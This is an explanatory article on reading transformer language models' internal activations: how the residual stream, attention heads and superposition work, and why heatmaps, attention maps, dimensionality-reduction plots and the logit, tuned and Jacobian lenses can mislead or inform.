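# Reading a language model's internal activity as it generates text: what visualisations of activations can and cannot show

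## What happens inside a language model when it writes a token?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The network takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Each run through the network is a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes along the way are activations.

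Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can copy every activation to disk. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a neural network learns, not what it learns, so the activations aren't labelled with their meanings. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those meanings, and they present many of their results as pictures, such as heatmaps, tables of words and diagrams of influence. Judging such a picture requires some knowledge of where the activations come from and how they depend on one another.

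### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. Northeastern's *Week 1*, the opening notes of a course on interpretability, uses the example text "Miles Davis plays the". For simplicity, we treat each word as one token. A good model gives "trumpet" a high probability as the next token.

The model first looks up each token in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Each token position gets its own vector, so the four words give four vectors. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers, and 48 blocks of computation that each vector passes through, according to the blogger nostalgebraist in *interpreting GPT*. Vectors in current models are usually several thousand numbers long.

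Each block, or layer, has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Neither replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

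where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is what the attention part of layer $k$ added and $m_k$ is what its feed-forward part added. This is convenient for anyone who wants to inspect the model, because one can take a sum apart and ask how much each layer put in.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $t$, the head compares the query at $t$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $t$. It turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function does this) and takes the weighted average of the values:

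$$\alpha_{tj} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad r_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps $r_t$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at $t$. For example, at the final "the", a head could put most of its weight on "Davis" and move whatever information about the musician the value vector there contains. The attention weights determine only which positions the information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what information is moved. Elhage and colleagues treat these as separate questions.

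Without attention, the model could predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues analyse a transformer with no layers, which can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Given only "the", such a model would have little basis for predicting "trumpet" over thousands of other nouns.

The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that makes it longer, typically by a factor of four. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (the classic choice sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a model's parameters. These layers also seem to play a large part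 in recalling facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software then draws a token, usually after adjusting the scores or probabilities. For the reasoning mode of its Qwen3 models, Alibaba's Qwen team recommends a temperature of 0.6, which means dividing the scores by 0.6 before the softmax to favour the most probable tokens. The team also recommends keeping only the 20 most probable tokens, and only as many of the top ones as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, and it warns users against always taking the top token.

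The forward pass ends in probabilities, and a random draw then picks the token. Suppose "trumpet" had a probability of 60% and "horn" 10%, and "horn" was drawn. The activations can account for the 10%, but not for why the draw picked "horn" over "trumpet".

### Through the layers and along the text

We can picture the activations as a grid, with token positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Within a forward pass, results move up through the layers, and attention also carries them right, to later positions. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that no path inside the network leads back down. A result that first appears in layer 40 is available to layers 41 and above, at that position and later ones, but it can reach layer 5 only if the model writes a token that carries it. That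 token then enters at the bottom of the grid as a new embedding.

This limits how many steps in a row a model can take without writing anything down, which is a large part of why models do better on hard problems when they first write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimated the limit for Google's Gemma 3 models by bounding the longest chain of elementary operations in which each needs the result of the one before. At maximum text length, the bound is 4,490 operations for the smallest model they analysed and 11,662 for the largest. These are upper bounds, so the true figures could be lower, and they don't measure the amount of parallel work, which is vast. In a standard transformer, the depth is proportional to the number of layers, and Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial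 Depth*, find that it has grown only slowly in openly available models. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's frontier models within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Information from higher layers can return to lower layers only through the written tokens, but later positions also receive information directly from earlier positions at the same layer. When the model computes its 500th token, the attention heads in every layer use the keys and values of the 499 earlier positions at that layer. Software normally stores these in a "KV cache" to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The keys and values at layer 30 are computed from the residual stream entering that layer, so they can carry intermediate results that never appear in the text. For example, if the layers below have already combined "Miles" and "Davis" into a representation of a jazz trumpeter,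 every later position can use that representation even though the word "trumpeter" appears nowhere in the text.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the store of keys and values takes 136 kilobytes per token in the Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, compared with a few bytes for the token's identity. But the store holds no independent information, because the model computes keys and values from the residual stream using fixed matrices and, for keys, a rotation that depends on position. When Qasim and colleagues discarded the store and recomputed everything, all six models they tested wrote exactly the same 30 tokens as before, with the most likely token chosen each time. Anyone who has the model's weights and a recording of the residual stream at every layer can therefore compute the keys and values.

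Many recent models change this standard design in ways that affect what information a later token can use. In three of every four layers of *Olmo 3* (2025), each token can attend only to a window of 4,096 tokens. Information from older text has to reach it through the remaining layers or by passing from one window to the next. Qwen's Qwen3.6 27B replaces standard attention in three of every four layers with Gated DeltaNet, a mechanism that compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state and updates it with each token. Those layers don't store a separate entry for "Davis" that a later position could look up.

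### Readouts, interventions and features

An activation can be a single number, such as the value of one neuron, or a vector, such as the residual stream at "Davis" after layer 20. A readout is any translation of an activation into something a person can read, such as a score, a label, a sentence, or a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. A readout that produces a ranked list of vocabulary tokens is called a lens. An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to an activation during a forward pass to see how the output changes.

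Claims about meaning generally need both a readout and an intervention. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. This readout shows a correlation. They would conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept only if raising or lowering its activity also moved the model's output towards or away from blue things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides such claims into six levels. At the lowest level, a decoder recovers information about a concept from the activations better than chance. At the highest, an account of the computation correctly predicts the effects of changes that were not used to build it. Much of the confusion about visualisations comes from treating evidence at the low end of this scale as evidence at the high end.

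Few neurons behave like the one in the example. Many respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Single entries of the residual stream are even less likely to have a clear meaning. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix to match, and the model would behave identically, so there is no particular reason for the 3,071st number in the vector to mean anything by itself.

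Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that they take to represent one concept each. The strength of a feature $\phi$ in an activation $h$ is the projection $\phi \cdot h$, and the activation would be approximately a sum of features, each multiplied by its strength. This picture is an assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, and it works well for many concepts but badly for some. For example, researchers have found days of the week and months arranged in circles, although Shi and colleagues note that the interpretation of these circles is contested. For this reason, Barez and colleagues define a feature more loosely, as any geometric structure whose activity both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it.

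### Superposition

A space of 5,120 dimensions can hold at most 5,120 directions at right angles to one another. A model trained on a large share of all written text could presumably use more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using feature directions that are not all at right angles.

The smallest example, which Shi and colleagues work through, stores two features in a single number. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ each be 0 or 1, and store $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of 1 means that the first feature is present, and −1 means that the second is. This scheme fails only when both are present, because $h$ is then 0, as it is when neither is present. If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, or once in ten thousand inputs for $p = 0.01$. At that rate, decoding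 $h$ by this rule recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, while a linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. So when a readout detects little trace of a concept, the concept may still be stored in a form that a different kind of readout could recover.

Three features can fit into two dimensions with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, with strength 1, a measurement along its own direction gives 1 and a measurement along each of the others gives −½. These unwanted readings are called interference, and setting negative numbers to zero removes them. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an input with no active features. This arrangement therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

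More dimensions make the overlap cheaper. A standard formula in Shi and colleagues' survey gives the smallest value that the worst overlap between any two directions could possibly have. For 100,000 directions in 5,120 dimensions it comes to about 0.014, on a scale where 1 means that the directions coincide. (The formula gives a floor and does not promise that an arrangement reaching it exists.)

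Large language models may use superposition, but this is less certain than the term's frequent use suggests. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed it in very small networks, where features formed triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes, but called it very unclear what would generalise to real ones. There is certainly pressure on large models to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of them must send their results through it. The hypothesis also fits polysemantic neurons and the millions of directions that later methods have extracted from trained models, many of which are easier to interpret than neurons.

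None of this settles whether superposition occurs. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. They add that the extraction methods can return interpretable directions where there is no superposition. They still classed superposition as a hypothesis in November 2026, which seems right. Either way, a single number in the record may help represent many concepts.

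### The size of the record

Take a model with 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, which are the dimensions of Qwen3.6 27B, and let it process 1,000 tokens, or roughly two pages of text. Recording the residual stream once per layer gives

$$64 \times 5{,}120 \times 1{,}000 = 327{,}680{,}000$$

numbers, about 328 million. At one pixel per number they would fill some forty 4K screens. The rest is larger still. With 27,648 neurons in each feed-forward layer, an ordinary figure for a model of this width, the neurons add about 1.8 billion numbers. If every layer used standard attention with 40 heads, the attention weights would add another 1.3 billion, and they grow with the square of the length of the text.

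Nobody can look at all of that, so whoever makes a visualisation has to choose what to record, how to reduce it and how to label what is left. For example, the plots in *interpreting GPT* cover 20 tokens, for which GPT-2's residual stream contains about 1.5 million numbers. nostalgebraist recorded the output of every other block, to save space, and left out the attention weights and the neurons. Each cell of the grid keeps only the token that scores highest when one applies the unembedding early, and shows that token's text with a colour for its score. The result is a coloured grid of roughly 500 words.

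The token that ends up on top is usually already near the top of the list by the middle layers, according to nostalgebraist's plot of its rank at each layer. The grid made from the same recording shows only each layer's top guess, which can make it look as though the model reaches its prediction late. After "model with 175", for example, the grid has "million" in the middle layers and only later changes to a comma (the correct word was "billion").

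Sometimes the viewer chooses part of what a visualisation shows. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses an interactive display with a similar grid of top tokens and a heatmap that tracks only the tokens a user has pinned. In one example, the prompt asks the model to count to five and introspect, the pinned words include "halfway" and "done", and the heatmap shows where in the grid these rank highly. Pinning other words would produce a different heatmap from the same forward pass. The display's labels are also limited to single tokens from the vocabulary, and the paper acknowledges that many important concepts take more than one token to name.

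## What do plots of raw activations and attention show?

The most direct pictures of a model's activity show activations without translating them into words. A heatmap gives each recorded number a colour, an attention map does the same for attention weights, and a scatter plot shows each residual-stream vector as a point. These plots are easy to make, but readers can easily infer too much from them.

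### Heatmaps of activation size

The simplest heatmap shows the residual stream vectors after one layer, with token positions along one axis, vector dimensions along the other, and each cell coloured by the size of the number. To fit every layer into one picture, people often keep a single number per position and layer, such as the vector's length (its norm) or its largest entry. This discards the vector's direction, which matters because features are thought to be directions.

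A few very large numbers tend to dominate these plots. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Timkey and Van Schijndel first identified the phenomenon in 2021, in GPT-2. For *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Tian and colleagues ran 24 recent open models on 5,000 texts and recorded each model's largest activation. In Gemma 3 27B it was 696,320, in a vector whose entries had a median size of 31. If a heatmap of that vector used 256 evenly spaced shades, each shade would span 2,720, and most cells would get the same darkest shade. Chen and colleagues use a logarithmic colour scale for their heatmap, which makes small values visible but makes a tenfold difference look like a modest change of shade.

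The largest activations carry little information about the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early steps, mostly feed-forward, write extreme values into a few dimensions at a few positions. Because the residual stream is a running sum, these values stay there through the middle layers, until late layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. The affected position is usually the first one in the text, and sometimes a full stop or a line break. Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, and over 98% produced the extreme values in each of seven models. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed linear map to it in every prompt, and this map pushes it towards the direction that triggers these values.

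Nor does a large number in the residual stream necessarily have a large influence. Before each attention or feed-forward part reads the stream, most current models rescale the vector to a fixed length:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\lVert h \rVert$ is the norm. Take a vector of 5,120 entries in which one entry is 10,000 and the rest are about 1. After rescaling, the large entry is about 72 and the others are about 0.007. Without the large entry, the others would have stayed at about 1. The spike has nearly erased everything else at that position from what the next part of the model reads.

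Some dimensions are large at almost every position, not just the first, and appear as stripes in a heatmap. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found them in Qwen3, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. The stripes don't depend on the input, and the learned weight that multiplies such a dimension after rescaling is tiny, for example 0.006 where the average is 1. The dimension therefore shrinks all the others during rescaling and then contributes little itself, so a stripe is not good evidence of a concept that is always active. Models seem to rely on this shrinking, since training diverged when Qiu and colleagues capped a model's residual-stream values at 100. When they instead gave the model a learned gate that could do the rescaling, the large values shrank and the model performed slightly better.

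Heatmaps are most useful for comparisons. If two prompts differ in one word, subtracting one recording from the other largely cancels the stripes they share and shows the layers and positions where the activations differ. The colours don't show what the difference means or whether later layers use it.

### Attention maps and the dispute over them

An attention map shows the weights $\alpha_{tj}$ of one head, with a row for each position $t$ that receives information and a column for each position $j$ that supplies it. A model with 64 layers and 40 heads per layer produces 2,560 maps for every text, so people often average them over heads or layers, which hides any head that does something unusual. The map doesn't show the value vectors, the output matrix, or what the feed-forward parts and later layers do with the head's output.

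The words along the axes can also mislead. In the first layer, the column labelled "Davis" stands for the word "Davis". By layer 30, the vector at that position also contains information from "Miles" and any other earlier word. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, report that the similarity between a position's vector and its original embedding drops substantially by the middle layers. They also shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the attention maps still looked linguistically structured. They seem to have judged this by eye, so I would give it less weight than a measurement, but most people also judge attention maps by eye.

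The argument over whether attention explains a prediction began with older, simpler models. These recurrent networks read a text in both directions, took one attention-weighted average over the words, and classified the text from that average. Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the weights explained the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither was consistently true. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient measure (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word) averaged 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model that didn't mix information between words before applying attention.

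Jain and Wallace's best-known example is a negative review in which the model attends mainly to the word "waste". They constructed a second set of attention weights that emphasised other words, including "was", and the model's output stayed at 0.01, meaning the review was almost certainly negative. A heatmap of the second set would suggest a different explanation for the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text, whereas a trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. With 179 words in an average review, it is also unsurprising that many weightings lead to the same yes-or-no answer, and an explanation can be good without being the only one.

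They then tested a news classifier with all its attention weights fixed to be equal. It scored 0.960 instead of 0.964, so the learned weights barely affected performance on that task and could explain little about it. In a more direct test, they took a network that processes each word in isolation and made it combine the words using preset attention weights. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make similar predictions with different attention. On one of the medical datasets, though, this last set of weights worked as well as the original model's.

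I think the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Attention weights can contain information about which words matter, as Wiegreffe and Pinter found, without identifying the words responsible for a particular prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) concluded that anyone who wants to rank input words by importance should use a method designed for that, such as gradients.

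### Attention sinks

In large language models, many heads put a large share of their attention weight on the first token, whatever it is, a problem the 2019 papers didn't address. Xiao and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks in 2023. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) summarises their explanation: a head's weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) cites earlier work that found sinks even in sequences of random tokens.

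The large activations described above help to produce attention sinks. Rescaling turns a position with a spike into nearly the same vector in every prompt, so its key is also nearly constant, and a head can learn queries that match it by default. But sinks can also form without spikes. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with extra normalisation steps. Its largest activation was 92, compared with 3,818 in the standard version, but their measure of how common sinks are fell only from 46% to 42%. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) likewise concludes that no single mechanism produces sinks in all models.

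Sink tokens usually have small value vectors, so a high weight on one moves little information. Suppose a head at the final "the" puts 80% of its weight on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.05, and 20% on "Davis", whose value vector has length 1. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.04 and "Davis" one of length 0.2. The first token looks four times as important as "Davis" on the map, but the vector "Davis" contributes is five times as long. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector gives a better picture but still ignores what the later layers do.

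Another common fix is to delete the first column and rescale the rows, but this hides how inactive the head was. In the example, "Davis" would go from 20% to 100%, the same as if the head had attended only to "Davis". Deleting one column can also miss other sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports weaker ones that arise in the middle layers, across 11 model families. Some newer models have few visible sinks. GPT-OSS has a learned bias in each softmax that serves the same purpose as a sink, so its attention maps look different from Qwen3's for reasons unrelated to the text.

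By 2026 the debate had largely moved from attention maps to interventions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that only changing a head and observing the effect can establish that it drives a computation. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), Dangal and Shakya intervened on attention itself by adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head. This raised the attention these tokens received by 16–24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama, a 3-billion-parameter Llama showed preliminary signs of harm, and the effects in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. Yet replacing prepositions with a neutral token did specific damage in OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the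 contents of their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive.

This is evidence against reading much into average attention. It is weaker evidence about individual heads, because pushing every head in the same direction is a crude intervention, the models were small, and the authors confirmed the increase in attention only at short range. One firm conclusion from a head's map is that the head moved almost nothing directly from a position where its weight is close to zero, unless the value vector there was unusually large. A high weight shows only that the head could have moved something from that position.

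### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

A scatter plot has to reduce thousands of dimensions to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction $w_1$ along which the vectors vary most, and then the direction $w_2$, at right angles to it, along which they vary most in what remains. Each vector $h$ becomes the point

$$\big(w_1 \cdot (h - \mu),\; w_2 \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector. PCA discards everything in the other directions, including any feature that varies little but matters a great deal. A projection like this can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Points that are far apart in the plot are therefore at least that far apart in the model, while points that overlap may not be close at all.

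t-SNE and UMAP, the other two common methods, don't allow even that inference. t-SNE converts the distances from each vector to the others into probabilities that they are its neighbours, then moves points around the page until the neighbours there match as closely as possible. UMAP builds a graph of near neighbours and lays it out in two dimensions. Both are good at showing which vectors have similar neighbours, but the sizes of the clusters and the distances between them are unreliable.

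Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, applied PCA and UMAP to GPT-2 and an early Llama model. Most of their work went into keeping large vectors from dominating the plots. For example, if 999 vectors have a norm of 100 and one has a norm of 10,000, that one accounts for about 91% of the sum of squares, and the first PCA axis does little more than separate it from the rest. Ning and colleagues therefore usually left out the first token, and in many plots scaled all vectors to length one.

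Scaling doesn't help when the same dimension is large in every vector. Cosine similarity is a standard measure of whether two vectors point the same way. If two vectors of 5,120 entries both have 500 in the same position and unrelated values of 1 and −1 everywhere else, their cosine similarity is 0.98. Subtracting the average vector first removes such a shared offset.

Ning and colleagues left out the first token and found that the outputs of attention and feed-forward parts occupy separate regions. The separation persisted across repeated runs of UMAP, which gives a different layout each time, though in three of six runs for Llama a few outlying points squeezed the rest of the plot into a smaller area. They also found that token positions in GPT-2 form a helix. These findings concern how the architecture organises its vectors. For many of the PCA plots, they averaged over dozens of texts,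 which makes the pattern clearer but removes the differences between texts.

### Smooth paths and random walks

Joining the points of a scatter plot in order turns it into a path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that pure noise produces smooth paths, so a smooth path alone is not evidence that a model is working its way towards an answer.

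Consider a walk $x_t = \xi_1 + \dots + \xi_t$ in which every step $\xi$ has length 1 and a random direction. In a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, random directions are almost at right angles to one another, so $\xi_s \cdot \xi_t \approx 0$ for different steps. The product of two points on the walk then depends only on the steps they share:

$$x_s \cdot x_t \approx \min(s, t)$$

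The picture PCA draws depends only on these products, so nearly every such walk gives the same picture. For a long walk of $n$ steps, the $k$-th coordinate is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t / n)$, and its share of the variance is

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first coordinate accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the first two coordinates trace a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the predicted curves very closely. We should therefore expect a smoothly bending path, with three quarters of its variance in two dimensions, even from a random walk with no underlying structure.

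The residual stream at one position is a running sum of updates, as a network's weights are during training. If the updates from successive layers were unrelated and similar in size, the path from the first layer to the last would still be a smooth arc. To check for this, a researcher can shuffle the order of the updates, add them up again and redraw the plot. If the shuffled path is just as smooth, the smoothness is not evidence of an orderly computation. Paths along the text are different because each position starts from a new embedding, but a state that drifted slowly and at random could still trace an arc.

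### Plots of reasoning

Some pictures of reasoning paths don't show activations. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, plot how a model's preference among the options of a multiple-choice question changes as it writes its chain of thought. After each written step, they compute the probability of every option given the text so far, and define the distance from the text $s_i$ to the option $c_j$ as

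$$d(s_i, c_j) = p(c_j \mid s_i)^{-1/|c_j|}$$

where $|c_j|$ is the option's length in tokens. For a two-token option, a probability of 25% gives a distance of 2, and a probability of 4% gives a distance of 5. A question with five options yields five numbers per step, which they rescale to sum to one and reduce to two dimensions with t-SNE.

On 50 algebra problems, larger models' paths converged on the right answer faster. Wrong paths often settled early, in one case after 20–40% of the steps, while correct paths tended to settle in the last fifth. These results help show when a model settles on an answer, but they come entirely from output probabilities, so two models with very different internal computations could produce the same landscape.

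In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) plot activations from small models, built on GPT-2, that take six reasoning steps by passing vectors back into the network instead of writing words. In the PCA plots, the main axes track the step number, and the average paths for right and wrong answers nearly coincide. The orderly progression in these plots is therefore little evidence that the reasoning succeeded.

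Duraipandian and colleagues took their measurements in the original 768 dimensions, which avoids the distortions of plotting, but the results are still hard to interpret. Their discussion links correct answers in one of the two methods, CODI, to shorter paths, but their appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct answers in both. They also measure the cosine between each movement and the one before it, and describe CODI's mostly negative values as opposing transitions. Chance would produce some of these negative values. The cosine would average about 0 in a random walk, but about −0.5 in a series of unrelated random vectors, because each movement away from a point partly undoes the movement that led to it.

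## How can an intermediate activation be read as words?

The residual stream has the same width after every layer, so we can apply the unembedding to an intermediate layer's output. The simplest kind of lens does this to produce a ranked list of tokens for one position after one layer. A list of words is much easier to read than a heatmap or a scatter plot. But training fits the unembedding only to the last layer's output, so whether the words mean anything depends on how the lens handles the layers it skips.

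### Three ways to skip the remaining layers

Suppose we want to read $h_\ell$, the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers. Each layer adds its updates to the stream, so the final vector is

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

and the model's next-token probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L))$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding and norm is the rescaling step before it. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all replace the missing layers with a fixed matrix $A_\ell$ and a fixed vector $b_\ell$:

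$$\mathrm{lens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Both are the same for every prompt. The lenses differ only in where $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ come from.

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*, has no parameters to fit. It sets $A_\ell$ to the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ to zero, which amounts to deleting the sum above. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why this might work. Each layer adds to the stream, so a layer that does little leaves it in the same coordinates. Training also usually penalises large weights, which encourages the model to spread a computation over many small steps. Neither reason guarantees that the logit lens will work, because a model could rotate the stream at every layer and undo the rotation at the end. The logit lens would then show nonsense even though the model's output was unchanged.

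Some models do seem to change coordinates between layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens instead learns $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer by minimising

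$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, \mathrm{lens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the model's actual next-token distribution, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the lens's distribution is from it. The model's weights stay fixed during training. Belrose and colleagues trained the lens for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. The fitted lens predicted the model's output much better than the logit lens did.

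The Jacobian lens dates from July 2026, when Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th output number per unit of a very small change in the $j$-th input number. The Jacobian lens sets $b_\ell$ to zero and uses the average Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to the end:

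$$A_\ell = J_\ell, \qquad (J_\ell)_{ij} = \underset{\text{texts},\; t \le t'}{\text{average}}\; \frac{\partial\, h_L^{(t')}[i]}{\partial\, h_\ell^{(t)}[j]}$$

Here $h_\ell^{(t)}[j]$ is the $j$-th number in the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$.

The average covers many texts, every position $t$ where a small change could be made to the activation, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards that the change could affect. It therefore includes effects on later tokens as well as the next one. If the remaining layers did nothing, the Jacobian lens would give the same readout as the logit lens.

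Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, but ten texts were enough to beat the other two lenses in their tests. Most of the computation is in the backward passes, which compute slopes, because each text needs one for every dimension of the residual stream. Reading an activation with the finished $J_\ell$ takes one extra matrix multiplication.

### Why a fitted map skips ahead

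Gurnee and colleagues used all three lenses to read the same activations in a case where the model has to work out "Mars" to reach its answer, "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58 (layers are numbered from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth). The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" appeared only further down its list.

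The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output from whatever is in the activation, so if the activation contains "Mars" and the question is about colour, "red" is a good guess, even if the model hasn't worked it out yet. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to write, Nanda contrasts this kind of regression with a Jacobian. The regression predicts what the model will probably be thinking about at the end, given what it is thinking about now. The Jacobian estimates what the model would become more likely to say if it thought about the concept very slightly more, on an arbitrary prompt. Such a slight change is usually too small to set off the later processing that turns one concept into another.

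A toy model with one feature shows how this works. Let $x$ be the strength of a "spider" direction in the residual stream. The stream carries this direction to the output, where it adds $x$ to the score of the word "spider". The later layers also retrieve the number of legs a spider has and add $10 \cdot \max(0, x - 0.5)$ to the score of "eight". This added amount is zero unless $x$ exceeds 0.5. In the text used for fitting, $x$ is 1 at one position in a hundred and 0 everywhere else.

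A straight line fitted to these data has a slope of 1 for "spider" and 5 for "eight", because the score of "eight" is 0 when $x = 0$ and 5 when $x = 1$. So the fitted lens ranks "eight" first for an activation with $x = 1$. The averaged Jacobian also has a slope of 1 for "spider", but its slope for "eight" is 0.1, the average of 0 at 99% of positions and 10 at the remaining 1%. The Jacobian lens therefore ranks "spider" first, even though the activation and the later layers are the same.

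This works only if the intermediate can affect the output by some route of its own. Nanda uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why it often can. At "Jordan", the model retrieves facts about him before the text shows which one is needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but fairly likely to come up later, so slightly changing the activation at "Jordan" towards basketball raises the chance of that word later. This is a reason to average over later positions. Nanda points out that in Anthropic's tests, versions of the lens that used a single position were only slightly better than the logit lens.

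Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediates: two-step factual questions, word associations, questions in other languages, arithmetic, rhymes and typos. The Jacobian lens found the intermediates most reliably in all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small for factual questions and associations but large for the rest. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing for associations and rhymes, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. The test counted an intermediate as found if it ranked highly at any layer, which is easier than spotting it without knowing what to look for.

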